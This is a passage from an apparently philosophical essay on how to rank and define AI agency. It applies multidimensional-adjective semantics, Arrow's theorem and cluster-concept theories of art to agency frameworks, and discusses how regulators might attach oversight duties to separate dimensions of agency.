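Adjectives also differ in how many respects something must satisfy for them to apply. A person with a strong heart and failing kidneys isn't healthy, because "healthy" seems to require that nothing important is badly wrong. The same person is sick, because one serious problem is enough. If "agentic" worked like "healthy", it would make sense to rank systems by their lowest rating, and Claude would come first. If it worked like "sick", it would make sense to rank them by their highest rating, and Claude would tie with Waymo. People have used "healthy" and "sick" for centuries, so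 we can tell from usage how each word works. Researchers and companies have used "agentic" to describe software for a much shorter time, and in several senses, so there is less usage to consult.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe the overall meaning of a multidimensional adjective with an aggregation function, a rule that orders objects overall based on their standing on each dimension. The context may exclude some rules and leave several admissible. A comparison is then determinately true if it is true under every admissible rule, determinately false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. They tentatively suggest that most multidimensional adjectives have more than one admissible rule, so comparisons such as "healthier than" are often vague.

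Their account can give fairly definite results for the four systems if the dimensions' relative weights are limited, though the limit is hard to justify. Suppose the admissible rules are weighted sums of the original ratings in which no dimension counts more than twice as much as any other. Claude's score can then equal Waymo's but not exceed it, so Waymo is determinately at least as agentic. If the limit is raised to three times, the comparison between the two becomes vague, while the other five pairs keep the order they have in the unweighted sum.

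D'Ambrosio and Hedden would also describe the unsettled pairs differently from Dung, who says that neither system has more agency. They are sympathetic to the view that one of the two is at least as healthy, athletic or agentic as the other, but that it is indeterminate which. They argue from a series of possible versions of a person called Suzy. Her muscles and joints are always somewhat worse than Bill's, but her heart is slightly better in each version than in the last. The first version is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there is no clear point at which this changes, which looks like ordinary vagueness, as with "tall" or "bald". A similar series could compare Claude with driverless cars, each slightly more general than the one before. Neither description, though, would help an inspector decide which system to visit first.

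### Arrow's theorem with dimensions in place of voters

Economists have studied a very similar problem since the middle of the last century. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and some rule must turn these rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden replace the voters with dimensions and the candidates with the things being compared. The conditions then become:

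- Order only: the result depends only on the order of the objects on each dimension. Formally, if V₁, …, Vₙ are the ratings on the n dimensions, replacing them with f₁(V₁), …, fₙ(Vₙ) never changes the result, where each f is any function that keeps higher ratings higher.
- Full ranking: the rule compares every pair, and if x is at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
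- All cases: the rule works for every possible set of ratings.
- Agreement: if x is above y on every dimension, x is above y overall.
- Independence: the overall order of x and y depends only on the ratings of x and y.
- No dictator: there is no dimension such that whatever is higher on that dimension is always higher overall.

With a finite number of dimensions and at least three objects, no rule satisfies all six. Every rule for ranking AI systems therefore breaks at least one:

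| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Add the ratings, with or without weights | Order only |
| Take the lowest or highest rating | Order only |
| Rank only the pairs that Dung's rule settles | Full ranking |
| Rank x above y if x is ahead on more dimensions | Full ranking |
| Give a point for each system beaten on each dimension | Independence |
| Rank by one dimension and use the others to break ties | No dictator |

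The fourth rule, a majority vote among dimensions, seems to avoid the problem of unequal steps, because it never asks how far ahead a system is. But consider three systems with three dimensions each:

| System | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose one AI system counts as more agentic than another if it scores higher on at least two of three dimensions. System A scores higher than B on the first and second dimensions, B scores higher than C on the first and third, and C scores higher than A on the second and third. A is then more agentic than B, B more than C, and C more than A. This is Condorcet's paradox, which *Aggregating sets of judgments* describes as the way that majority votes between pairs can produce cyclical collective preferences. An inspector who had to begin with the most agentic of the three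 systems could not identify one.

A score based on comparisons between systems can violate independence. Suppose a system gets one point for each other system it beats on each dimension, and half a point for each tie. Among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, Waymo gets 9.5 points and Claude 8.5. If three more chatbots are added with the same ratings as ChatGPT-3.5, Claude gains 3.5 points from each, because it beats them on three dimensions and ties on generality, while Waymo gains only 3. Claude then leads Waymo by 19 points to 18.5, even though neither system's ratings have changed.

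If all six conditions applied to the word "healthier", the theorem would mean that nobody can say which of two people is healthier overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this kind of result implausible for most adjectives, because people use them without difficulty, and they conclude that at least one condition must not apply. They consider the agreement condition almost beyond dispute, and they think it reasonable in most cases to forbid a dictator. Their argument is somewhat weaker for "agentic", since it is less obvious that people use the word successfully for overall comparisons. The theorem still allows a combined score, but the score has to use more information than the order of the levels or violate one of the other conditions.

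### Ways to get a ranking

The most cautious option is to leave some pairs of systems unranked, as Dung does. Such a partial ordering needs no weights and stays the same however the levels are renumbered, but it ranks fewer pairs as dimensions are added. If dimensions varied independently and there were no ties, the chance that one of two systems would be ahead on every dimension would be 1 in 8 with four dimensions, 1 in 32 with six, and 1 in 128 with eight. More pairs can be ranked among the four example systems than these odds suggest, partly because their ratings tend to rise together and partly because some are tied. A partial ordering therefore works best when the dimensions are closely related, which is also when there is least reason to list them separately.

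Another answer is to make the scales comparable by specifying, for instance, that moving from generality level 2 to level 3 adds as much to a system's agency as moving from autonomy level 3 to level 4. That would drop the order-only condition and make weighted sums legitimate. But the levels don't contain this information. Generality is about mastering several kinds of task and autonomy is about needing a person's input, and it is hard to see what could make the two steps add equal or unequal amounts of agency.

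Measuring single dimensions better would not settle how to weigh them against each other. Suppose researchers measured goal complexity by task length in minutes but kept the six levels for autonomy. They could say that one system's tasks were sixty times as long as another's, but not how many levels of autonomy would match that difference. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), by Hedden and Nebel, deals with cases like this, where some dimensions have only an order and others have meaningful distances. They discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to pose a problem for combining such dimensions, and they argue that it depends on too restrictive a view of measurement and what it allows. If they are right, mixed scales don't prevent an overall ranking, but someone must still choose among the remaining rules for combining the dimensions.

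Weights are easier to defend when they serve a purpose. An insurer with records of many deployed agents could estimate how much each level of autonomy or efficacy adds to the expected cost of claims, and set its prices accordingly. Its score would be in money, which would make steps on different dimensions comparable, and the insurer could correct it if claims turned out higher or lower than predicted. But the score would measure expected cost rather than agency, since a careful driver and a careless one might be equally agentic and pay different premiums.

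Different purposes also call for different weights. An office that assigns human supervisors would probably give most weight to autonomy and efficacy, which would put Waymo first. A testing laboratory estimating how many kinds of task it must check might give most weight to generality and put Claude first. Their rankings would differ only because of the weights, and combining them into a verdict on overall agency would help neither the office nor the laboratory.

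The right weights may even depend on the kind of thing being compared. D'Ambrosio and Hedden give the example of athleticism, in which agility might count for less in a horse than in a basketball player. A horse and a player with the same speed, agility and endurance could then differ in overall athleticism. A regulator might similarly give efficacy more weight in hospital software than in games. That makes sense for a measure of risk. But two systems with identical profiles could then get different scores, and it would be odd to call one more of an agent than the other.

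### Putting some dimensions first

Some rankings avoid numerical weights by treating certain dimensions as more important. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* extends Arrow's theorem to groups of people whose preferences have several dimensions. Under conditions like Arrow's, one dimension dominates, even if people's preferences follow an orderly pattern within each dimension. The paper suggests lexicographic hierarchies as one type of procedure. These rank options by the most important dimension and use the next one only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match.

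The ranking of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's systems depends heavily on which dimension is compared first. If autonomy comes first, AlphaGo ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 even though it can only play Go. If generality comes first, ChatGPT-3.5 ranks above Waymo, however autonomous or effective Waymo is.

The consultancy EY has published a milder version for companies, *The six dimensions of AI agents* (2026). It lists two primary dimensions, goal complexity and independent execution, and four secondary ones: generality, adaptability, environmental complexity and impact. Four of the names match Shavit and colleagues' components, and the other two resemble Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality and efficacy. A company rates its system low, medium or high on each dimension. The page also advertises EY's services and reports no test of the scheme, so it is better evidence of how businesses use these lists than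 of how agency works.

It is unclear what "primary" means for the final ranking. According to the 2026 page, a system must have both primary capabilities to count as agentic, and its level depends on all six dimensions together. EY's *Six steps to enhance governance and increase agentic AI’s value* instead bases the degree of agenticness on the four secondary dimensions, once the primary ones have identified the system as agentic. These instructions can give different results. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings allow a rough comparison, with autonomy standing in for independent execution and efficacy for impact. If the primary dimensions come first, Waymo ranks above Claude, since they have the same goal complexity and Waymo is more autonomous. If only secondary dimensions count, generality and impact add up to 6 for both. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate the other two secondary dimensions.)

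EY's examples don't settle whether the dimensions can be combined into one score. EY treats an assistant that reviews vendor contracts as low to medium risk, with low goal complexity, low impact, and low to medium independent execution. It treats a group of agents that matches invoices to orders and approves payments as high risk, with high goal complexity, high independent execution, and medium impact. Almost any rule would rank the second system higher, because it is ahead on every dimension EY rates. It would be harder to rank a highly independent program with little impact against a closely supervised one that designs drugs. EY says governance must become more sophisticated as agenticness increases, but it gives no rule for comparing those two.

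### Why a rough score may be good enough

A defender of scores could answer that hard cases are less common than critics suggest. Among the four example systems, the ranking of three pairs doesn't depend on the weights at all, and the ranking of two more changes only under weights that few people would defend. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than Waymo only if g > 2a + 2e + c, so if the other three dimensions have equal weights, generality must count more than five times as much as each of them. AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 only if a > e + c + 2g, so autonomy must count more than four times as much as each of the others if those have equal weights.

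If the weights are drawn at random, with every division of 100% among the four dimensions equally likely, Waymo beats ChatGPT-3.5 in 17 out of 18 draws on average, ChatGPT-3.5 beats AlphaGo in 11 out of 12, and Waymo beats Claude in 3 out of 4. A majority vote among the dimensions, which ignores how far apart two systems are on each dimension, produces no cycle here. It ranks Waymo first, then Claude, ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, the same order as the plain sum.

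This defends the bottom half of the ranking well but is weaker at the top, where the choice of weights and small errors in the ratings both matter. If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had rated Claude one level higher on any dimension and Waymo one level lower on any, Claude would lead by 14 to 13. Errors of this size are likely, since Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed poorly about some attributes. The sample is also small, and probably unrepresentative because its four systems were chosen to illustrate a method. A list of current products built on similar models might contain many more close pairs.

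Decisions may require a ranking anyway. An office with two hundred systems to inspect and staff for twenty must choose which twenty to inspect. If it refuses to compare systems with different strengths, whoever draws up the schedule may still weigh them against each other without stating the weights. A published formula would at least let other people object to it. The office could also report how much each rank depends on the formula. If it used the original ratings and let no dimension count more than three times as much as another, Claude and Waymo would take the first two places, though their order would depend on the weights. ChatGPT-3.5 would be third and AlphaGo fourth.

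Anyone who combines the dimensions into one score should keep the profiles as well, because an inspector can't tell from a total of 14 what to check. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest continuous monitoring and a way to override the system when its autonomy is high, and more advanced methods of checking its objectives when its goals are complex.

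## Whether the lists are cluster concepts

Ranking Waymo above AlphaGo doesn't settle whether either is an agent. If a system is an agent whenever it has enough of the listed features, whichever they are, then agency is a cluster concept, and the lists are new versions of an idea philosophers have argued about since the 1950s. But some of the lists make certain features essential, so whether a list describes a cluster concept depends on its exact wording.

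### Family resemblance and clusters

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common. Section 66 compares board games, card games, ball games and others. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it isn't trying to beat anyone. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and some games take only luck. From one kind of game to the next, some similarities remain and others disappear. In section 67 he calls this pattern a family resemblance, because relatives may share a build, an eye colour or a walk without any one trait appearing in all of them. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if none runs the whole length.

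These remarks explain how a concept can apply to things that have no feature in common, but not how much their features must overlap. The paper *Philosophical Investigations 65ff* points out that philosophers haven't agreed on the details of the passage.

A cluster concept is a more definite version of the idea. Douglas Gasking wrote about such groupings in his 1960 paper *Clusters*. In *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*, Helliwell traces the version now common in the philosophy of art to Wittgenstein's discussion of proper names, which John Searle developed in 1958. Wittgenstein's example was Moses. People associate the name with several stories, such as that he led the Israelites out of Egypt and that Pharaoh's daughter took him from the Nile as a baby. Historians could disprove one or two of these stories without showing that Moses never existed, but disproving all of them probably would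 show that.

Berys Gaut applied the idea to art in *"Art" as a Cluster Concept* (2000). He holds that certain properties count towards an object's being art as a matter of what the concept means. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, break his account into four conditions:

- An object with all the properties on the list is art.
- Some smaller combinations are also enough, though it may be unclear exactly which.
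- No property on the list is necessary.
- An object with none of the properties is not art.

Gaut later proposed ten properties, including beauty, expressing emotion, being intellectually challenging, showing great skill and belonging to an established art form. Ancient Egyptian art isn't intellectually challenging, doesn't express an individual point of view, and didn't come from an intention to make art, but it qualifies because it has six of the other seven properties. Gaut allows one exception to the third condition, since he holds that art must be the product of an action. Longworth and Scarantino drop the third condition altogether. In their view, a concept can have necessary conditions and still differ from a traditional definition, as long as no single set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient.

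The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis used family resemblance differently in 1975. They asked people to list the attributes of items in categories such as furniture and fruit. The items that shared the most attributes with the rest of their category were also the ones people rated most typical, so a chair was a better example of furniture than a telephone. A prototype in this sense is a best example of a category, and other things belong to the category to the extent that they resemble it.

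Resemblance can't settle what belongs under a concept, however, because everything resembles everything else in some way. Longworth and Scarantino repeat Noël Carroll's remark that an alien carburettor resembles a Rodin sculpture, at least in that both are material objects. AI agents have prototypes too. Shavit and colleagues say that people commonly imagine an agent as a helper like HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*. A spreadsheet resembles HAL in running on a computer, but nobody would call it an agent for that reason.

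Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, added that some features occur together because a mechanism tends to keep them together. He called such a group of features a homeostatic property cluster. Members of a species, for example, share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors, even if no trait appears in every member. In *The Expanded Cluster Account of Art*, Murphy combines Boyd's theory with Gaut's, although Gaut's claim is about what a concept means, not why certain features occur together in the world.

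### How much, and which combination

Researchers can use a dimensional account to rate how much of each feature a system has without deciding which combinations make it an agent, just as they can measure wind, rain and air pressure precisely without deciding what counts as a storm. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, suggests thinking about agency in several dimensions instead of looking for "canonical definitions", and expects this to yield "a wide array of agents". This approach helps researchers compare agents but doesn't help them decide whether something is an agent.

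Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions with six levels each, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 possible profiles. A complete answer would sort all of them into agents, non-agents and unclear cases. Gaut's conditions are of limited help here because they treat each property as present or absent and ignore its level. Having "enough" of the features could mean high levels of a few or low levels of all of them, and someone could reasonably accept one and reject the other.

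If agency is a cluster concept in Gaut's sense, a system can lack any one feature and still be an agent, provided it has enough of the others. A simple first test is therefore to imagine a system with none of one feature and, where possible, high levels of the others, and check whether the paper's wording still allows it to be an agent.

| List | Feature at zero | Still an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity or efficacy | No |
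| | Autonomy | Probably not |
| | Generality | No, since it could do nothing at all |
| Dung | Goal-directedness | No |
| | Any other dimension | Yes |
| Shavit and colleagues | Any component | They draw no line, but agenticness may fall to zero |
| Chan and colleagues | Any characteristic | Apparently, but with less agency |
| Ngo | Planning | Only if "zero" still allows a few plans |
| | Any other trait | Yes |

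### Lists with a necessary condition

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are the most explicit in setting necessary conditions for agency. At the lowest level of goal complexity, they write, "An entity that does not pursue a goal is not an agent." They say the same of anything that can't interact with an environment and influence it. Because these conditions are necessary, their account is not a cluster account in Gaut's sense.

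They aren't consistent about influence, though. Their lowest grade of causal impact describes "an AI agent" that can only observe, and a footnote mentions "observation-only agents". They are probably using "agent" loosely for whatever system someone is assessing, rather than treating influence as one optional feature among several. They also introduce their four example systems as kinds of "AI agent or proto-agent" without saying which are which. A direct statement about what isn't an agent seems better evidence of their view than a label in a table.

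They never say that a system with no autonomy is not an agent, but their general characterisation of agents requires "limited external control", and such a system can act only as its principal dictates. A system at level 0 of generality can't perform any task in any domain, so it presumably can't pursue a goal either. Some generality is therefore necessary for agency, but only because agency requires having a goal.

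This makes it hard to see why they call generality "constitutive", especially since they admit that not every definition they survey mentions it. Their characterisation also refers to acting "across multiple domains", which AlphaGo can't do, yet they call it a specialised AI agent. They probably mean that greater generality adds to agency, not that every agent must have much of it.

They don't say what would be sufficient for agency. A thermostat would probably score 1 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 1 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, so it is above zero on all four. If that is enough, the thermostat is an agent. Otherwise, some higher combination of scores must be sufficient, and there could be several. The account could therefore still be a cluster in the sense Longworth and Scarantino allow, with necessary conditions and more than one way of meeting the rest.

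Dung considers what would make the sentence "System A is not an agent" true. His first answer is that A fails the minimal test on all five of his dimensions. This suggests that passing any one test would make A an agent, so no particular dimension would be necessary. The account would then meet all four of Gaut's conditions, though the cluster would be very undemanding because each feature would be enough by itself.

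But Dung also argues that a system without goals scores zero on every other dimension. He concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it is at least minimally goal-directed. This makes minimal goal-directedness both necessary and sufficient for agency, as in a traditional definition.

The two answers differ over the robot that moves at random. The robot starts its own movements and affects its surroundings, and Dung concedes that "strictly speaking" it might behave autonomously and efficaciously. He excludes it because real independence from outside control "arguably" requires having its own goals. That argument determines whether his account is a cluster or a definition.

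His examples fit the definition. He says that people with locked-in syndrome are agents although they lack efficacy, and that a bacterium is a minimal agent although it neither plans nor acts for reasons. Even a language model with no autonomy or efficacy would seem to qualify, because he thinks the best way to predict what a sufficiently complex one does is to assume that its goal is to predict text accurately. The other four dimensions describe only how much agency a system has and of what kind.

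Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, leans towards a similar view but leaves the question open. Crook collected features that several disciplines associate with agency and reduced them to eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's own goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. In a footnote, Crook calls some degree of goal-directedness a plausible necessary condition for agency. Crook's main example, a video recommender, rates high on goal-directedness and very low on reflexivity and embodiment. Crook describes modern AI systems like this one as neither traditional tools nor "full-blown agents" and declines to argue about whether they count as agents.

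### Lists without a clear boundary

Shavit and colleagues call agenticness "a property rather than a category" and see no clear line between agents and other systems. Its components together define how agentic a system is, rather than counting towards membership in a category as the features of a cluster concept do.

The parts of agenticness could still combine like a product, which is zero when any part is zero, or like a sum, which can be large even when one part is zero. The definition concerns how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals". A system that can't adapt at all can't do this to any degree, so agenticness seems more like a product. The white paper also describes Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as an early agentic system. This example shows that a narrow system can be agentic, but it doesn't show what happens when complexity is zero, because even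 a chessboard has some.

Chan and colleagues come closer to Gaut's wording when they call their four characteristics "associated with increasing agency", much as Gaut's properties count towards being art. A system can lack one of the characteristics and have the other three, and they say that any system with a degree of agency "is to some extent an agent". But Gaut's second condition requires them to say which combinations are enough, and they don't. Having more of the characteristics doesn't take a system across any boundary, because they only raise a quantity that is left undefined.

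Two of their remarks also fit badly with a cluster. They deny that factory robots have any agency, although the robots act without human help, so directness of impact can't be sufficient. They also describe keeping a human in the loop for autonomous weapons as a way "to ensure all agency rests with human controllers". A weapon that planned well but needed approval for every shot would then have no agency. Since they define a system as acting directly to the extent that there is no human in the loop, this would make directness of impact necessary. They are summarising somebody else's proposal there, so they may not have intended that implication.

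Ngo writes that agency "requires a combination of different abilities" and that there are many ways to be "less than maximally agentic". This describes departures from a full combination, much like departures from a prototype, although the full combination is an extreme and a prototype is a typical case. But he also says that a question-answering system could be "an agent lacking either planning or consequentialism", so neither seems necessary for agency. His reply to a comment, that a goal-directed agent scores highly on most of the criteria, is much closer to a cluster concept.

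If "most" means at least four of six, there are 15 ways to choose the four traits. Ngo's definitions rule some of these out, because consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility all concern plans. A system that considered no plans would have none of these traits and could at most be self-aware. So some planning is necessary, which leaves 10 combinations of planning and three other traits. Ngo's agent "lacking" planning presumably considers only a few plans, or very short ones. The comment therefore implies a cluster of the kind Longworth and Scarantino allow, but not one that meets all of Gaut's conditions.

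### Signs or ingredients

People who design tests and questionnaires distinguish reflective from formative measurement. In reflective measurement, the thing being measured causes the readings. A fever raises the readings of thermometers under the tongue and under the arm. The readings should rise together, and a nurse can leave one out without changing what the other measures. In formative measurement, the items make up the thing being measured. Sociologists may build a measure of socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. These don't have to rise together, and leaving out income changes what the measure means.

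Changing one item shows the difference between a sign of something and a part of it. Dipping a thermometer in hot tea raises the reading without giving anyone a fever, whereas a pay rise does raise a person's status on the sociologists' measure. Connecting a language model to a bank account raises its efficacy. This makes the model more of an agent if efficacy is part of agency, but if efficacy is only a sign of agency, the increase is misleading.

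Most of the lists are worded as formative. For Shavit and colleagues, agenticness "breaks down into several components", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their four properties "constitutive". Dung says that his five dimensions "jointly fully characterize agency", and Ngo describes abilities involved in being goal-directed. Chan and colleagues are less clear. They use "associated with", which could describe signs of agency, but also "tend to increase", which couldn't, because a sign of something doesn't increase it.

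If planning and autonomy were signs of one underlying property, products with plenty of one and none of the other would count against the list. Such products are consistent with a formative list, in which planning and autonomy are components of agency. But each item on a formative list needs a justification, because a different selection would measure something else.

Kenton and colleagues give a causal definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. This could be the underlying property, in which case flexibility and planning might be signs of agency. Permission to act without approval wouldn't be, since an operator can grant that to any program. A reflective list built on this definition would therefore be shorter than most governance lists.

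The features that people take as signs of agency may also differ from the ones that matter. Crook cites psychological research suggesting that people recognise agents mainly by their bodies, self-propelled movement, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. A runner who meets a growling stray dog notices all of these and may choose another route. The same person may not see a video recommender as an agent, because it has no body and acts only when someone uses the site. Yet it learns, adapts to each user and pursues its objective effectively, which can make it hard to deal with if more viewing conflicts with what the user wants from life. A list based on what people associate with agents might therefore give too much weight to visible features.

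### Whether training could be Boyd's mechanism

The features might also occur together for a causal reason, as Boyd's theory requires. Training may be one cause, since Ngo argues that open-ended tasks select for several of the traits he lists at once. Commercial pressure may be another, since Shavit and colleagues expect many systems to be more useful the more agentic they are, provided that developers design them safely. For example, an assistant that writes code, runs it and corrects the mistakes saves its user several steps.

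But in a homeostatic cluster, the mechanism has to resist departures as well as raise several features together. In a species, interbreeding keeps mixing traits, and animals with combinations that work badly tend to leave fewer descendants. Buyers of AI systems often accept uneven combinations or even prefer them. A driverless car doesn't need much generality, and a bank may want an assistant that plans well but can't move money. Some researchers also try to keep agency low on purpose. Ngo mentions quantilisation, in which a system chooses at random from among the better options instead of always taking the best one.

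Training also accounts for only some of the traits on most lists. Autonomy and efficacy depend largely on the permissions and connections that operators choose, so they would belong to the cluster only loosely. Boyd's theory fits Ngo's traits better, particularly if Yudkowsky is right that they are hard to separate in very capable systems. Each trait would then make the others more useful, so the mechanism linking them would be inside the systems and might survive attempts to separate the traits.

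Researchers could test this by training models to plan less, then training them further on difficult tasks without rewarding planning directly. If planning came back in many of the models, along with the traits that usually accompany it, that would be good evidence of a mechanism. A correlation between these traits in commercial products would be weaker evidence, because many products use the same few models and companies copy one another.

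A positive result would raise a problem for comparisons with animals. On Boyd's theory, a kind is defined partly by the mechanism that makes its features occur together. Animals' planning and flexibility come from evolution and those of AI systems from training, so animal agents and AI agents could be two kinds with similar features. A plausible reply is that evolution and training are both forms of selection for success at varied tasks, but a mechanism that general predicts less about which features should occur together.

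Even if a mechanism made Ngo's six traits always occur together, that would not settle what "agent" means, because someone could still hold that only planning is essential to the concept.

### Rewriting a cluster as a definition

A finite cluster seems to be just a long definition, because one can list all the combinations that are enough and join them with "or". Longworth and Scarantino accept this and think it an improvement. Suppose that features P and Q together are enough for a concept C, and so are Q, R and S. If nothing else is enough, then:

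C ↔ (P ∧ Q) ∨ (Q ∧ R ∧ S)

Here ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Each bracket must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make it insufficient. In this example Q is necessary because it appears in both brackets, but neither bracket as a whole is necessary. Ngo's comment would produce a definition with ten brackets, each combining planning with three of the other five traits.

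Requiring minimal brackets fixes a flaw that Aaron Meskin found in Gaut's account. Suppose somebody adds "made on a Thursday" to the ten properties of art. An object with all eleven is still art, some smaller combinations are still enough to make an object art, no property is necessary, and an object with none of the eleven still isn't art. The longer list therefore meets all four conditions, and being made on a Thursday counts towards being art. Requiring minimal brackets excludes that property, because any combination that is enough with it is also enough without it.

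The same requirement would help determine which features belong on a list of agency's features. Anyone proposing a feature would have to describe a combination that makes a system an agent but would not if that feature were removed. Wissuchek and Zschech's normative alignment probably fails this test, since burglars violate norms and are still agents.

In *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), Gaut replied to his critics that art is a cluster concept and so cannot be defined. Part of this dispute is about the word "definition". Gaut requires a definition to give conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, while Longworth and Scarantino accept any set of conditions that make something what it is.

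Wittgenstein considers a similar move at the end of section 67, where someone claims that the things under a concept do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all their common properties. He replies that this is only playing with words, since one might as well say that the continuous overlapping of the fibres runs through the whole thread. This is a good reply to someone who claims to have found a hidden common feature, but a weaker one to someone who only wants to know which combinations of properties are enough, because the disjunction would list them.

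A better reply is that nobody can finish writing the definition. Morris Weitz argued in 1956 that art is an open concept, because artists keep producing works that meet conditions nobody had foreseen. AI developers may do the same. Longworth and Scarantino answer that novelty doesn't make definition impossible, and that a definition can leave it vague whether certain combinations are enough. This deals with borderline cases made up of known features, but a feature nobody has thought of yet would require a new bracket and therefore a new definition.

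### Whether anything could refute a cluster account

If people can always add features or combinations, a cluster account may accommodate any counterexample. Gaut says that when his account conflicts with clear intuitions about art, people should change the list of properties and keep the form of the account. If they found an artwork with none of the ten properties, he would add another. Longworth and Scarantino consider it an advantage that their version easily handles counterexamples to traditional definitions, since a work without beauty can qualify through some other combination. But defenders of a traditional definition could also save it by changing its conditions after every counterexample. Gaut can't fairly reject traditional definitions for their past failures while allowing himself unlimited revisions.

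Someone who can add features whenever a case looks wrong can reach any verdict. Chan and colleagues' verdict on factory robots shows how this can happen with agency, because it relies on features that their list doesn't mention.

A cluster account can avoid the charge if its defenders commit to a rule before looking at new cases. Suppose the rule is that a system is an agent if it rates highly on any three of the four characteristics. A chess program that finds its own strategy, plans far ahead and pursues victory, but only recommends moves to a human player, would then be an agent. Anyone sure that it isn't would have a counterexample, and the defenders would have to either accept that the program is an agent or give up the rule.

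Necessary conditions carry a similar risk. A completely paralysed person who could still think and plan couldn't influence anything, but would surely still be an agent, at least for a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could answer that their condition applies only to AI systems, but if engineers cut off all of a system's outputs while it went on planning, it isn't obvious that it would stop being an agent at that moment.

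## Whether rules can be built on dimensions of agency

A regulator can leave open whether a disconnected system is still an agent, but must decide which duties apply to which systems. Dimensions of agency vary by degree, but a duty either applies or doesn't, so lawmakers need a way to get from one to the other. Laws often do this by setting a threshold, such as the blood alcohol limit for drivers. With several dimensions, lawmakers could set a threshold on one of them, set a threshold on a combined score, or attach a different duty to each dimension.

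Suppose a law requires an emergency override for every system with an autonomy rating of at least 3. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example ratings, the law would cover AlphaGo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo. AlphaGo can't affect anything beyond the board, so its override would protect nobody. ChatGPT-3.5, rated 2, would be exempt. That is sensible for an override, but the exemption would be a mistake if the law instead required warnings to users about bad advice.

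A score depends on its weights, and it also lets a low rating on one dimension cancel a high rating on another. Suppose the law covers systems whose four ratings add up to at least 14. Only Waymo qualifies. If the company restricted its cars to one kind of driving and their generality rating dropped by one level, the total would fall to 13 and the cars would be exempt, even though they would still carry passengers through traffic without a driver.

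### A different duty for each dimension

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that identical standards for very different agents will create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. They would use each dimension to settle a separate matter:

- Autonomy sets the strength of oversight. The more a system does alone, the fewer chances a person has to notice a mistake.
- Efficacy sets the safety requirements, which become stricter as a system can do more.
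- Goal complexity sets the method of checking alignment, meaning whether the system pursues the goals people intended. An inspector can check a simple goal by looking at the result, but a system with many subgoals may get one of them badly wrong while the overall result looks fine.
- Generality sets the scope of the rules. One regulator can probably cover a specialised system, while a general one may affect many parts of society.

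The table shows how this works with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of Waymo's car. They don't draft rules for the car, so the duties in the last column are only illustrations.

| Dimension | Rating | What it decides | A possible duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Strength of oversight | Staff monitor the cars remotely and can stop any of them |
| Efficacy | 4 | Safety requirements | The company shows that a car stops safely when a sensor fails |
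| Goal complexity | 4 | Method of checking alignment | Testers create situations in which speed, comfort and safety conflict |
| Generality | 2 | Scope of the rules | Road-safety law covers nearly everything the car does |

If the company then let the car's software order and pay for a passenger's dinner, the software's generality would rise and consumer and payment law would become relevant, but nobody would have to repeat the sensor tests. If duties instead applied above a threshold on a single score, the same change might trigger either all of the duties or none of them.

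Some duties also come in degrees. A law can require more frequent inspections or more insurance at each higher level, so that a small difference in rating changes a company's obligations only slightly.

Rules can't treat the dimensions entirely separately, though, because the acceptable level of autonomy depends on efficacy. An oversight duty triggered by autonomy alone would put a heavy burden on a program that only plays a simulated game. A better rule would apply the duty when, for example, autonomy is at least 4 *and* efficacy is at least 2. This rule needs two thresholds but no weights, because a high rating on one dimension can't offset a low rating on the other.

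### The case for using autonomy alone

Four dimensions with six levels each give officials 24 descriptions to interpret. A single scale would be simpler, and autonomy is the usual candidate, partly because developers can control it directly.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels by the user's role, and illustrate them with an agent that helps to write a research report:

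1. Operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as summarising an article.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent divide up the tasks, and the user can take over any of them.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, for instance on which studies to explore further.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission, such as for a login.
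5. Observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

The model, tools and environment are the same at every level of autonomy, so the developer can choose the level without changing the agent's capabilities. Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean what an agent can do with its tools, and they treat it as separate from autonomy. In their terms, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

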